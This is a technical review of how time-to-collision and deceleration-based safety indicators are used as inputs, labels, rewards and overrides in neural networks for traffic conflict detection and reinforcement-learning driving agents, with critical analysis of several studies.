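
Islam and Das developed *HERMES* for cameras at intersections with traffic lights. The network treats each video frame as a graph, with vehicles and pedestrians as nodes and links between those near each other. Each node has nine numbers for the road user's position, speed, acceleration and heading. Each link has six numbers for distance, relative speed, DRAC, heading difference and the two components of relative velocity.

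The network processes a scene in four steps:

1. Each node collects information from the nodes linked to it. The six numbers on a link help to set how much weight the neighbour gets.
2. The network recalculates the numbers on the links and repeats the first step.
3. It combines all the nodes in a frame into one description, giving more weight to road users whose links have a high DRAC. This step is called pooling.
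4. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory as it works through a sequence, processes eight successive frames and outputs the probability of a conflict.

The labels come from a formula. A frame counts as a conflict if the TTC is below 3 s between two vehicles less than 5 m apart, or between a vehicle and a pedestrian less than 3 m apart. A sequence counts as a conflict if any of its eight frames does. The label describes the same frames as the inputs, so the network recognises conflicts but does not forecast them.

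Islam and Das calculated TTC and DRAC for every pair, but they left TTC out of the inputs because the labels depend on it. They acknowledge that the task is still partly circular, because the links include the distance and relative speed.

The program sets DRAC to zero where it is undefined and discards values above 10 m/s² as probable tracking errors. But a car closing at 8 m/s from 3 m away has a DRAC of 10.7 m/s², and that could be a real emergency. If the program discards the value but keeps the link, the DRAC input becomes zero, the same as for a pair in no danger, and the network would have to detect the emergency from the distance and relative speed.

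#### What DRAC adds

The main data set covers nearly ten hours of one day in San Marcos, Texas, and contains 109,028 sequences, of which 18.9 percent are conflicts. On evening recordings not used in training, the network detected 95.7 percent of conflicts at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. A Transformer, which received a summary of each frame, detected 81.0 percent, and the tree-based XGBoost detected 61.5 percent.

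This gap arises partly because each label depends on the distance and speed of one pair of road users, which the graph keeps together. XGBoost received statistics such as the smallest distance and the highest relative speed in a sequence, and these may come from different pairs.

Without retraining, the network detected 91.5 percent of conflicts at an intersection in Coldwater, Michigan, again at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Only 5.8 percent of the test sequences there were conflicts, so nearly half of its alarms would have been false. The same formula produced the labels at both sites, so the test shows that the network can recognise conflicts as that formula defines them at a second intersection, but it provides no evidence about crashes.

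Islam and Das used a smaller version of the network to test how much each part contributes. They trained every variant for ten passes through the data, with five random starting points.

| Variant | AUC | Conflicts detected at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No links between road users | 0.954 | 73.3% |
| Links with distance and relative speed | 0.965 | 76.8% |
| The same, plus DRAC | 0.961 | 74.9% |
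| All six numbers, pooling weighted by DRAC | 0.962 | 75.1% |
| All six numbers, pooling with equal weights | 0.968 | 78.8% |

Adding DRAC to distance and relative speed did not help. This is unsurprising, because DRAC is calculated from those two numbers and so adds no information. Weighting by DRAC also did worse than equal weights, by a margin larger than the variation between runs.

One possible reason is that the printed DRAC formula uses the full relative speed even when the road users are not approaching each other. Two cars that have just passed each other in opposite lanes, each travelling at 8 m/s and now 15 m apart, get a DRAC of 8.5 m/s², so pooling would concentrate on them although they are in no danger.

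Islam and Das kept DRAC in the final network because they say it completes the physical description of each interaction. They attribute the lack of gain partly to the short training. Longer training might have changed the ranking, but they report no such test for the final network, which has two rounds of message passing and more than twice as many parameters. The final network also recalculates each link's numbers before pooling, so the position that held DRAC now holds a learned mixture of all the link's numbers and the states of both road users. The pooling weights come from this mixture. Calling the pooling "DRAC-guided" is misleading, because how much of DRAC remains in the mixture depends on training.

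### A threshold as the firing point of a neuron

Del Re, Sabry and Olaverri-Monreal built a much smaller network to predict when a person will brake. In *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026), they object that a fixed threshold treats a brief dip below the limit and a long period just above it as completely different. A spiking neuron can respond to both. It stores a value U, called its potential, and at each time step updates it by

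U_t = β·U_(t−1) + I_t

where I is the present input and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old potential that remains. When U reaches the neuron's threshold, the neuron emits a spike and U returns to zero.

If β is zero, the neuron is an ordinary threshold on the input. Otherwise, moderate inputs can add up over successive steps. In a hypothetical example, β is 0.5 and inverse TTC stays at 0.4 per second (a TTC of 2.5 s). The network's starting threshold for inverse TTC is 0.67 per second (a TTC of 1.5 s). The potential rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and then 0.7, so the neuron fires at the third step even though TTC stays well above 1.5 s.

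#### Why the inputs are inverses

The network's inputs are inverse time headway, inverse TTC and DRAC. Inverse TTC stays finite in calm traffic, so sensor error has little effect on it there. For example, with a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 0.1 m/s, a speed error of 0.5 m/s can cut TTC from 300 s to 50 s, but it changes inverse TTC by only 0.017 per second.

The inverses also increase as danger increases. An accumulating neuron fires when its inputs are large, so ordinary TTC would make it fire on an empty road. Del Re and colleagues also restricted the weights between neurons to zero or positive values, so the network could not correct this by learning a negative weight.

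#### Fifty-four braking episodes

The data come from nine people in a driving simulator with a moving platform. An automated car followed a lead car at 80 km/h, with a target gap of 5 or 10 m, until the lead car braked at 3, 4.5 or 6 m/s². Participants could press the brake whenever they felt unsafe, and in some runs the cars would collide unless the participant braked.

Del Re and his colleagues turned each increase in brake pressure into a target that starts to rise before the braking and peaks when braking begins. They trained a separate network for each person on that person's six runs. Each network has two hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons, and even the smaller version has more than a hundred parameters.

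In the published example, from one participant, the spikes generally line up with the braking, including some reactions that no fixed threshold explains, but there are also missed reactions and spikes without braking. The networks had no separate test data, and Del Re and his colleagues accept that their results do not generalise. They did not train any version with an input removed, so the study provides no evidence on which indicator matters.

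Inverse headway may add little once the cars are following each other. At 80 km/h, it is 2.2 per second at a gap of 10 m and 4.4 at 5 m. Both values are well above the neuron's starting threshold of 1, which training raised only slightly. If the car held its target gap, the neuron would have fired at every time step before the leader braked. Because a spike is either present or absent, its output would have been the same at 5 m as at 10 m.

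#### Reading the learned thresholds

Training gave inverse TTC the highest β and DRAC the lowest, so in these networks the effect of a moderate approach builds up over time, while DRAC matters only at the moment it is high. People plausibly react this way, but nine people are too few to establish it.

A threshold cannot be interpreted without its β, because a steady input eventually fires the neuron if it exceeds (1 − β) times the threshold. With β = 0.5, a starting limit of 1.5 s becomes 3 s for a sustained approach, and with β = 0.9 it becomes 15 s. The effect also depends on the time step, because a neuron that updates ten times as often adds up ten times as many inputs per second.

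### Thirty-six inputs and two thousand raters

The third network predicts the risk perceived from a passenger's point of view. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 2,164 people watched online videos of simulated motorway scenes involving an automated car. The 105 scenes were of four kinds: the car ahead braking hard, a car merging in front and then braking, a car changing lane towards the automated car, and the automated car merging. After each six-second clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10, which produced 141,628 usable ratings.

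#### From ratings to a curve

One rating per clip does not show when the risk rose or fell, so the researchers reconstructed a curve of felt risk with a value every tenth of a second. They assumed that felt risk rises quickly and fades slowly after each scripted event, such as a neighbouring car starting to brake. The shape of this response came from an earlier simulator study, in which 25 people squeezed a handset to show how much risk they felt. The researchers then scaled the responses so that the curve's highest point in each clip matched the rating. On nine simulator scenes they had set aside, the reconstructed curve differed from the handset readings by 0.29 points on average.

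#### DRAC along two axes

The network has 36 inputs, the current value and five-second average of each of 18 signals. The signals include the speeds and accelerations of both vehicles, and the distance, relative speed and relative acceleration both along and across the road. Two hidden layers of 1,000 units each turn these inputs into a risk score.

Four of the 18 signals are versions of DRAC, two for motion along the road and two for motion across it. In each pair, one uses the vehicles' actual motion and the other uses adjusted speeds that allow for a vehicle unexpectedly moving towards the other. Each signal is zero when the vehicles are not closing in its direction. The formula omits the factor of 2, but rescaling the inputs cancels the difference.

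*Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour*, a thesis on the same research, also concludes that perceived risk depends on conditions along and across the road and on the uncertain behaviour of nearby vehicles. But when DRAC is calculated separately for each direction, the lateral value ignores the distance along the road. A car 3.5 m to the side and drifting closer at 1 m/s has a lateral DRAC of 0.3 m/s² whether it is beside the automated car or 50 m ahead, where it is harmless. The lateral value can also become large after a merge, when the two cars are almost in line and the sideways distance is close to zero.

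#### Results and attribution

The researchers tested the network on scenes it had not been trained on. Its average error was 0.51 points, against 1.62 and 2.12 for two existing formulas for perceived risk that they had also fitted to the training scenes. The error is low partly because the curves cover a narrow range. In the hard-braking scenes, the middle third of all moments had a risk score between 1.8 and 2.5, so a constant guess would often be close. The predicted and reconstructed curves also rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.81 within a scene, which is better evidence that the network works.

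He, Li and colleagues then used Shapley values to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. A higher DRAC, a shorter distance and a higher speed each tended to raise the predicted risk.

The researchers sorted the inputs into "conflict cues", which include DRAC, acceleration and relative speed, and "stability cues", which are mainly distances and speeds. At medium risk, conflict cues accounted for 42.5 percent of the total contribution while felt risk was stable and 58.2 percent while it was rising. At high risk, the corresponding shares were 40.0 and 59.1 percent. Stability cues contributed more again when felt risk was falling.

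These shares are for the whole group of conflict cues, not DRAC alone. The group contains ten of the 18 signals, so a network that relied on all signals equally would give it 56 percent. The pattern may also partly reflect how the researchers built the curves, which start to rise when a car brakes or changes lane. DRAC and acceleration change at the same moments, so they would be associated with rising risk even if passengers were reacting to something else.

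Another problem is that the researchers calculated Shapley values as if the inputs varied independently. DRAC depends on distance and relative speed, so the method includes impossible situations, such as a short gap and a high closing speed with a DRAC of zero. It may therefore split the credit arbitrarily among the three inputs. The researchers did not retrain the network without DRAC, which would have shown whether DRAC improves its predictions.

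### Why felt risk and crash risk can part

The second and third networks learn from human reactions, which are not a direct measure of danger. He, Li and colleagues state that they did not compare perceived risk with objective risk. Their participants watched a screen, so they could not feel the braking or take control.

The ratings depended much more on the gap than on how hard the leader braked. In the hard-braking scenes, the effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.321 for the gap (5, 15 or 25 m) and 0.006 for the braking rate (2, 5 or 8 m/s²). Yet the leader's braking rate greatly affects how hard the follower has to brake. For example, if both cars travel at 100 km/h, 25 m apart, and the follower reacts after one second, it has to brake at 2.0 m/s² to avoid a crash when the leader brakes to a stop at 2 m/s². When the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower has to brake at 8.5 m/s²,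 close to the limit of its tyres. The effect sizes exaggerate the contrast, because the gap is visible in every clip and the braking in only some. Still, passengers who judge mainly by the gap will underrate some emergencies.

Felt risk can also include the danger of tailgating, which TTC and DRAC don't capture. Average felt risk was 5.4 in a clip of an automated car following closely and 2.8 in a clip in which the car ahead braked, although peak felt risk was nearly the same in both.

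A passenger cannot judge how quickly the automated car will react or whether it has detected an obstacle. A short gap may therefore feel more dangerous than it is when the car can brake within 0.35 s. A ride may also feel calm until the car hits something that its sensors missed. A model of felt risk could help the car avoid alarming its passengers, which might prevent unnecessary takeovers. However, a developer could not use the model's score as a crash probability.

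*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines perceived and physical risk in the training target. The perceived risk is a field around the car based on how drivers perceive danger, and the physical risk is a term that depends on kinetic energy, and so on how severe a collision would be. The network learns to predict the combined score from the vehicles' past movements, so it can search large collections of recordings for dangerous scenes without calculating the score frame by frame. It had an AUC of 0.792 on one of the two data sets. The combined score still depends on the weight given to each kind of risk.

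### How to encode the indicators

The three networks treat the same problems differently:

| | *HERMES* | Spiking network | Perceived-risk network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Left out | Inverse | Left out |
| DRAC at matched speeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very high DRAC | Excluded above 10 m/s² | No limit described | No limit described |
| History | Eight frames | Decaying potential | Five-second average |
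| Gap and speeds also given | Yes | No | Yes |

Inverse TTC is usually a better input than TTC. Most networks rescale each input by its average and spread, so a few TTC values of several hundred seconds would compress the difference between 1 s and 2 s to almost nothing. The inverse can also keep its sign, with negative values meaning that the gap is opening. The spiking network discards this information by setting all negative values to zero.

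None of the three networks uses MTTC, and its inverse would be harder to handle because it can jump abruptly. For example, a follower 5 m behind its leader and closing at 10 m/s has a DRAC of 10 m/s². If it brakes at exactly that rate relative to the leader, the vehicles just touch after 1 s, and inverse MTTC is 1 per second. If it brakes very slightly harder, they never touch and inverse MTTC drops to zero, so a small error in the acceleration could switch the input between a strong warning and none. A smoother alternative for closing vehicles is DRAC plus the follower's acceleration relative to the leader. This sum is positive when MTTC predicts a collision and negative when it does not, and it changes sign without a jump.

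DRAC and inverse TTC both grow without limit as the gap approaches zero, so they need a cap. Capping DRAC at 10 m/s² is safer than deleting higher values, which may end up as zero. Hardly any road car can brake at 10 m/s², so the difference between 12 and 40 matters little.

**Missing values.** A DRAC of zero should mean that the vehicles are not closing. If the sensor lost track of a vehicle, a zero wrongly indicates that no braking is needed. *HERMES* replaces missing numbers, other than undefined DRAC values, with the training average, which is also a guess. A separate input can indicate whether the value was measured, undefined or lost.

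An average over several seconds is useful mainly alongside the present value. Suppose DRAC rises steadily from 0 to 4 m/s² during the last second of a five-second window. The average is only 0.4 m/s², which suggests little danger by itself, but the much higher present value shows that the danger is growing. The window must also end at the present, because a car on the road cannot measure future values. The supplement describing the perceived-risk network calls its window "past" in one place and "centred" in another, and a centred window would include the next 2.5 seconds.

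In the *HERMES* tests, adding history raised the AUC from 0.852 with a single frame to about 0.962 with eight frames, whichever method the model used to combine them. Part of this gain may come from the labels, because a conflict in any of the eight frames counts and a single frame cannot reveal all such conflicts.

Whether an indicator helps a network that already has the gap and the speeds probably depends on the network's size. A large network can learn to square and divide, and in *HERMES* supplying precomputed DRAC brought no gain. The spiking network has few neurons and only positive weights, so it could hardly calculate the ratios from raw motion. The formulas calculate them for it, but any error in the formulas also reaches the network, which has no other measurements to correct it with.

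## A merging agent trained by reinforcement learning, with TTC as input and override

The models in the last two sections describe traffic without changing it. A driving agent chooses the speeds and lanes that determine its next TTC, so it can learn to keep TTC acceptable without driving safely. In an early example, *Optimizing Controllers of Swarm Robotic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, 2023) trained simulated cars to merge from a motorway ramp. The agent received TTC as an input describing the surrounding traffic, and an override replaced its action when TTC fell below 3 s. The override cut collisions by half or more. Later work has also put TTC into the reward and has compared TTC overrides with learned ones.

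### The task and its reward

The cars start at random positions on the main road and the ramp. They have to merge, drive along a stretch of the main road and leave by an exit ramp. The easier version has four automated cars and six others that follow standard rules for keeping distance and changing lanes. The harder version has eight of each and an obstacle on the main road. At every step a neural network picks one of five actions for each automated car: speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on.

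Nie trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. PPO makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected, and limits how much the probabilities can change in one update.

A car earns 100 points for arriving, loses 50 for a collision, gains 0.2 for speeding up and loses 0.05 for changing lane. If a manoeuvre ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise leads to arrival, its expected reward, ignoring the small terms, is 100(1 − p) − 50p, which is positive whenever p is below two thirds. A car that would otherwise stay stuck on the ramp can therefore gain, on average, from a manoeuvre that is more likely to fail than to succeed, so most of the caution has to come from the override.

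### TTC as a view of the traffic

A standard neural network needs an input of fixed size, but the number of cars nearby keeps changing. The usual solution is a table with a row for each neighbour. Nie's comparison agent uses a table of 16 rows, each with a car's position, its speed and a flag for whether the row is in use. But swapping two cars' rows changes the input even though the traffic is the same, so the network has to learn the same response for many orderings.

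Nie's agent receives a grid instead. The program calculates a TTC for each combination of three speeds (slower, current and faster) and three lanes (left, current and right), and marks it in one of ten time slots. The grid always has 3 × 3 × 10 = 90 cells, so adding a car changes only which cells are marked. The order of the cars no longer matters because each entry belongs to a lane and a speed.

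Suppose a leader is 30 m ahead and 5 m/s slower, and the speed options are 5 m/s apart. TTC is 6 s at the current speed, 3 s at the faster one and undefined at the slower one, so the grid shows the effect of each speed choice. The grid also partly captures the danger of tailgating, which TTC at the current speed misses. With a gap of 5 m and equal speeds, the entry for the current speed is empty, but the entry for the faster speed is 1 s. This shows the agent that speeding up is dangerous, but not that the leader might brake.

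The grid discards information to achieve this. It omits a second car hidden behind the leader, and any car that is close but not on a collision course at any of the three speeds. The graph networks described earlier also handle any number of neighbours in any order, while keeping each one's gap and speed.

### The override, step by step

The override relies on the automated cars exchanging messages:

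1. Each car calculates the TTC that would follow from its network's chosen action and broadcasts it.
2. The cars sort themselves by TTC, smallest first.
3. The car with the smallest TTC recalculates it for every available action. If TTC is below 3 s, the car takes the action with the highest TTC instead of the network's choice.
4. The car broadcasts its new target lane and speed, and the next car repeats the third step using them.

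To cover tailgating at matched speed, Nie calculates TTC for constant speed, for acceleration and for deceleration.

The procedure makes collisions less likely but can't rule them out. Each car ignores automated cars that have not yet chosen an action. The most endangered car chooses first, so it plans only around the other traffic, and the remaining automated cars have to fit around it. By the time the last car chooses, every action may have a TTC below 3 s. The override also checks only one action ahead, so it can move a car into a lane where it has no safe action at the next step.

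The override was active during training, and the program recorded the replacement actions for the network to learn from. The network's training data therefore rarely included the results of its own most dangerous choices. Nie did not test a trained network with the override switched off, which would have shown how much the network depended on the override.

### Results with and without the override

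The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| | Positions and speeds | TTC grid | TTC grid and override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task: arrivals (of 4) | 2.31 | 2.33 | 3.1 |
| Easier task: collisions | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| Easier task: speed | 23.9 m/s | 28.1 m/s | 27.8 m/s |
| Harder task: arrivals (of 8) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Harder task: collisions | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Harder task: speed | 23.7 m/s | 23.0 m/s | 27.1 m/s |

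The override cut collisions by two thirds in the easier task and by about half in the harder one, without slowing the cars. The harder task still had about one collision for every six automated cars.

The grid alone made no difference to arrivals in the easier task but nearly doubled them in the harder one. That fits the argument about changing neighbours, although the harder task also added an obstacle. Nie did not combine the override with the table of positions and speeds because the table contains no TTC, although TTC can be calculated from positions and speeds. Without that combination, it is unknown how much the grid helps an agent that already has the override.

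Nie also compared TTC limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 s on the harder task. Collisions were lowest at 3 s. At 1 s the results varied widely because the override often acted too late. Above 3 s collisions rose with the limit, because the override replaced more of the network's actions and plans less far ahead than the network. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, for example, a 9 s limit covers every leader within 45 m, so in dense traffic the override would choose most of the actions.

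### Later work on merging

*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses the 3 s limit, applying it before the agent acts. A vehicle in the lane that others are joining may choose only accelerations that keep its TTC above 3 s, both to the vehicle ahead and to the one behind. *Z-Merge* (2025) instead puts TTC in the reward, with a penalty when TTC to the leader falls to 1.2 s. It adds a penalty that grows as a car nears the end of the ramp lane, to keep cars from stopping there.

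*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) compares the two uses of TTC for cars joining a platoon, a line of vehicles under coordinated control. Without TTC in the reward, the agents collided relatively often when the platoon's lane was busy. Adding an external check that required a TTC of at least 2 s before a lane change and 1 s before a speed change cut collisions to 0.1 percent or less. The cars instead abandoned the manoeuvre in the cases where they would have crashed, which is much better than crashing but shows that the agents had not learned to merge in those cases.

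### A TTC reward in full

A car-following agent from 2025 shows how TTC works as a reward. Huang, Lee and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Control Framework Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to choose a car's acceleration a, with one formula for emergencies and another for normal driving. If TTC is below 2 s, the reward for a step is

ΔTTC − a/(1 + |a|)

where ΔTTC is the change in TTC during the step. Braking at 3 m/s² adds 0.75, accelerating at 3 m/s² costs 0.75, and the second term never exceeds 1 in size. If TTC is 2 s or more, the reward is

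N(h; 0.3) + N(h; 1.5) − c − 0.1·|Δh| − 0.1·|a|

where h is the time headway, Δh is its change and c is a positive constant. N(h; σ) is a bell curve centred on a headway of 1.5 s, with the formula exp(−(h − 1.5)²/(2σ²))/(σ√(2π)). The narrow curve rewards a headway very close to 1.5 s, and the wide one guides the agent back from further away.

The reward includes headway terms because a TTC penalty can't discourage tailgating at matched speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes other rewards that also combine headway terms to prevent tailgating with TTC penalties for imminent collisions.

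### Satisfying the formula but not its purpose

An agent can avoid the emergency formula and still drive dangerously. An agent closing on a queue at 20 m/s with a TTC of 2.1 s counts as driving normally, although it needs to brake at 4.8 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it closes at 2 m/s from 3.8 m, TTC is 1.9 s and the emergency formula applies, although braking at 0.6 m/s² would be enough.

The switch between formulas also leaves a loophole. The agent still receives the normal reward for the step in which TTC drops below 2 s, so it is not penalized for that drop. Once below the limit, it is rewarded for braking and for the recovery of TTC. For example, with a gap of 9.75 m, a closing speed of 5 m/s and 0.1 s steps, it receives about 0.77 per step for braking at 3 m/s². Whether the agent gains by deliberately dropping below the limit depends on the constant c, which sets the value of normal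 driving.

The trained agent did not use this loophole to maximise its reward. In simulation its TTC stayed above 2 s, but its headway settled near 0.9 s, well short of the 1.5 s that earns the highest reward. It also kept about 0.9 s in a real Toyota on an expressway. The combined reward from the two bell curves at 0.9 s is only a quarter to two thirds of that at 1.5 s, depending on whether the published widths are standard deviations or variances. Training had probably stalled at a mediocre solution, and TTC could not move the agent away from it at matched speed. A headway of 0.9 s may be safe for a system that reacts in 0.35 s, but it is shorter than the designers intended.

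Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the TTC above 2 s as evidence of safety. They criticise a conventional controller for approaching a "dangerously low 3-second margin", although a 3 s margin is safer by their own limit.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) gives clearer evidence that agents drive at the edge of a limit. In its roundabout tests, a filter blocks any action that it can't certify as safe. The trained cars typically enter when a circulating car is more than 1.39 s from the merge point, while human drivers wait until it is more than 3.89 s away. The agents enter whenever the filter allows it, even if the circulating car has to brake, and this helped to cut travel time by 14 percent. Some of the difference may be a real gain in efficiency, because connected cars can share their plans, while human drivers can't know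 what the other car intends. In mixed traffic, the same habit would make a person who has the right of way brake.

An agent can also exploit an indicator when it is rewarded for creating danger. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) trained an agent to find situations in which a mobile robot would collide. The agent earned reward by repeatedly creating medium-risk situations without ever causing a crash. It stopped doing this when the reward was changed from the sum of the risks in a run to the highest risk.

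A heavy penalty can instead stop an agent from driving. In *DriveMind* (2025), agents that only lost points for collisions barely moved. *SceneFactory* (2026) has a reward with ten terms, including a TTC penalty and a penalty for driving below 1 m/s, and its weights needed extensive tuning. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by a TTC factor that never falls below 0.1, so poor driving reduces that reward without making it negative. Separate penalties apply when TTC is nearly critical.

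### Richer risk rewards

A collision penalty alone gives an agent no feedback until it crashes, and the cost of waiting can outweigh it. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent behind a stationary obstacle may learn to crash, because the accumulated penalty for standing still exceeds the penalty for a collision. The paper replaces simple TTC and headway terms with a safe distance for the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as it can while the agent accelerates for 0.3 s before braking moderately. With the paper's settings, two cars both travelling at 6 m/s need a gap of 7.4 m, so the reward penalises tailgating even when the closing speed is zero.

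For crossing paths they kept TTC, on a logarithmic scale:

penalty = −log₁₀(TTC/7)

The penalty is zero when TTC is above 7 s, rises to 0.30 at 3.5 s and 0.67 at 1.5 s, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.7 s. It changes fastest at low TTC, where an extra second matters most.

Their tests used intersections without traffic lights at three traffic densities.

| | Collisions without risk terms | Collisions with risk terms | Off-road without risk terms | Off-road with risk terms |
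|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Medium density | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| High density | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by 16 to 24 percentage points, but the agents left the road much more often, perhaps because they swerved to keep their distance from other cars. The combined rate of collisions and off-road incidents fell by 9 to 15 points. Abouelazm and colleagues call the additional off-road incidents a necessary trade-off, but a car that leaves the road may hit a pedestrian or a tree. They did not train an agent with a plain TTC reward, so the table does not show that the more complex formula is better than TTC.

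*Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025) compared safety terms in the reward at a simulated roundabout. Its own term is based on a forecast of how much the vehicles' paths will overlap over a short period. Collision rates were 21.75 percent without a safety term, 12.5 percent with a distance term, 10.25 percent with a TTC term and 3 percent with the forecast. The TTC term more than halved the collision rate, but it missed interactions that a forecast of several vehicles' paths could anticipate.

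Other designs account for the severity of a collision, which TTC leaves out. *BAP-SRL* (2026) converts TTC into a collision probability and multiplies it by the expected harm, so a fast approach is rated riskier than a slow one with the same TTC. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, also multiply probability by harm, but they calculate the probability from predicted paths and train the agent to maximise its reward while keeping its accumulated risk below a set limit. Training increases the penalty on risk for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. The developer can therefore set a risk limit instead of guessing how many metres of progress are worth one second of TTC.

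### What the reward teaches an agent to watch

A reward can also affect which parts of a scene an agent's network uses. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compared three agents trained on recordings from Waymo's cars. Their networks divide a fixed amount of attention, a set of learned weights, among the inputs. One agent's reward only penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. Another's also rewarded progress along the route. The "complete" reward added a comfort term, a speed-limit term and a TTC penalty of

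0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5).

The TTC penalty is 0.1 at a TTC of 0.75 s and cannot exceed 0.2. A step that makes progress earns a reward of 0.2, so the TTC penalty alone cannot make the net reward for that step negative.

The agent with the complete reward gave 5.6 percent of its attention to other road users, against 4.2 percent for the agent without the three extra terms, and half as much to its planned route. Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report a "vigilance prior", meaning that the agent gives others more attention even in calm periods. This held in 16 of 26 scenarios, where the increase averaged 151 percent. That average leaves out the ten scenarios in which the difference was absent or reversed. The paper counts any period with a TTC above 2.4 s as calm, which includes tailgating at matched speed.

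The comparison can't isolate the effect of TTC because the comfort and speed-limit terms also changed. Nor did greater attention come with safer driving in this sample. The agent with the TTC penalty ended 8 of the 50 scenarios early by crashing or leaving the road, and the agent without it ended none early, though their accuracy on the full validation set was almost the same. *DiDrive* (2026) similarly warns that a stronger response from its risk module can be a false alarm. Attention can show that a reward has changed the network, but driving tests are needed to tell whether the driving has improved.

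### A TTC rule against a learned controller

*iPrism* (Cui, Jha and colleagues, 2024) compared a TTC override with a learned one. Each could replace the actions of the same driving agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. The TTC rule brakes for a vehicle in the car's path. The learned controller uses camera images to decide whether to intervene, in most tests by braking.

The learned controller's reward uses an indicator called the Safety-Threat Indicator (STI), based on escape routes. A program simulates the paths that the car could take over the next few seconds, with different steering and acceleration, and measures the space they cover without a collision. If E is that space on an empty road and T is the space left by the traffic,

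STI = (E − T)/E.

An STI of 0 means that the other vehicles block no escape routes, and 1 means that no escape route remains. A car in the next lane raises STI by blocking a lane change, even if it is not on a collision course. The reward also includes progress and a penalty for intervening.

Cui and colleagues created about 1,000 variations of each of several accident types. In a ghost cut-in, a car overtakes from behind and swerves in, while in a lead cut-in, the car is already ahead in the next lane. The table shows how many of the driving agent's accidents each controller prevented.

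| Type | Accidents without a controller | Prevented by TTC rule | Prevented by learned controller | Learned controller without STI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost cut-in | 519 | 0% | 49% | 1% |
| Lead cut-in | 170 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Leader slows down | 118 | 92% | 87% | 86% |
| Hit from behind | 770 | not reported | 37% | not reported |

According to the study's summary, the TTC rule prevented 30.7 percent of accidents and the learned controller 67.8 percent. The TTC average excludes being hit from behind, while the learned controller's includes it. Both averages also give each accident type equal weight, however many accidents it contains. Over the three types that both controllers faced, the learned controller prevented 522 of 807 accidents, or 65 percent, and the TTC rule 108, or 13 percent. The gap is therefore wider than the summary suggests, and it comes entirely from cut-ins. The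 TTC rule was slightly better when the vehicle ahead slowed down in the same lane, which is the situation TTC was designed for.

The TTC rule could not react to a cut-in until the other car entered the path, the problem described earlier for Regulation 157. It began braking 3.7 s later than the learned controller in lead cut-ins and 0.6 s later in ghost cut-ins.

Several features of the test favoured the learned controller. Cui and colleagues trained it on one scenario of each accident type and tested it on variations of that type, so it could learn what kind of danger to expect. When they combined the ghost cut-in with a roundabout and a different driving agent, it prevented only 18.6 percent of the accidents. The published collision rates count the driving agent's own accidents minus those prevented, so they omit any crash that a controller caused in a scenario the agent would have survived.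 The test also had no ordinary traffic, so it does not show how often the learned controller would brake for a car in the next lane that was staying in its lane.

The experiment also varied both the indicator and the method of control. The learned controller without STI prevented almost no cut-in accidents, so learning alone was not enough. A controller trained with TTC in its reward would have shown how much of the remaining advantage came from the choice of indicator.

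### When a fixed check is worth having

An engineer can work out beforehand when a fixed TTC check will act, test it at the limit and explain it to a regulator. The check needs no training data, and a developer can attach it to a finished agent. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for highway merging with a distance check that changes the executed action but not the trained network. In the roundabout study that compared TTC with a path forecast, a simple guard added after training reduced the collision rate from 3 percent to below 1 percent without lowering the success rate.

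However, braking, the usual response, can create a new conflict with the vehicle behind. Suppose a follower is 15 m behind and closing at 5 m/s, a TTC of 3 s. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the follower's TTC drops to 1.5 s within half a second. In iPrism's rear-end scenarios, braking often made the situation worse, so Cui and colleagues let the controller accelerate as well. A check can reduce this risk by calculating TTC to the vehicle behind before it acts, as the platoon study did, but sometimes no action will satisfy the TTC limits both ahead and behind.

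A more cautious check produces false triggers. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested a check that guarantees no collision with a crossing car, whatever that car does. As the delay in observing the other car grew, the check stepped in earlier and for longer, because it always assumed the worst case, even when the worst case did not occur. A looser limit would let the car proceed but remove the guarantee.

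A fixed check is also only partly independent of the agent. It usually relies on the same sensors, so neither can respond to a vehicle that the sensors miss. If the check is active during training, the agent can learn to rely on it, as the roundabout cars did when they entered at the smallest gap the filter allowed. A developer can detect this by switching the check off in simulation and counting how often the agent crashes. An agent that needs the check several times an hour is using an emergency measure as part of its normal driving, and any error in the TTC calculation could then cause a crash.

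## The NAVSIM benchmark: TTC as a pass-or-fail score for learned planners

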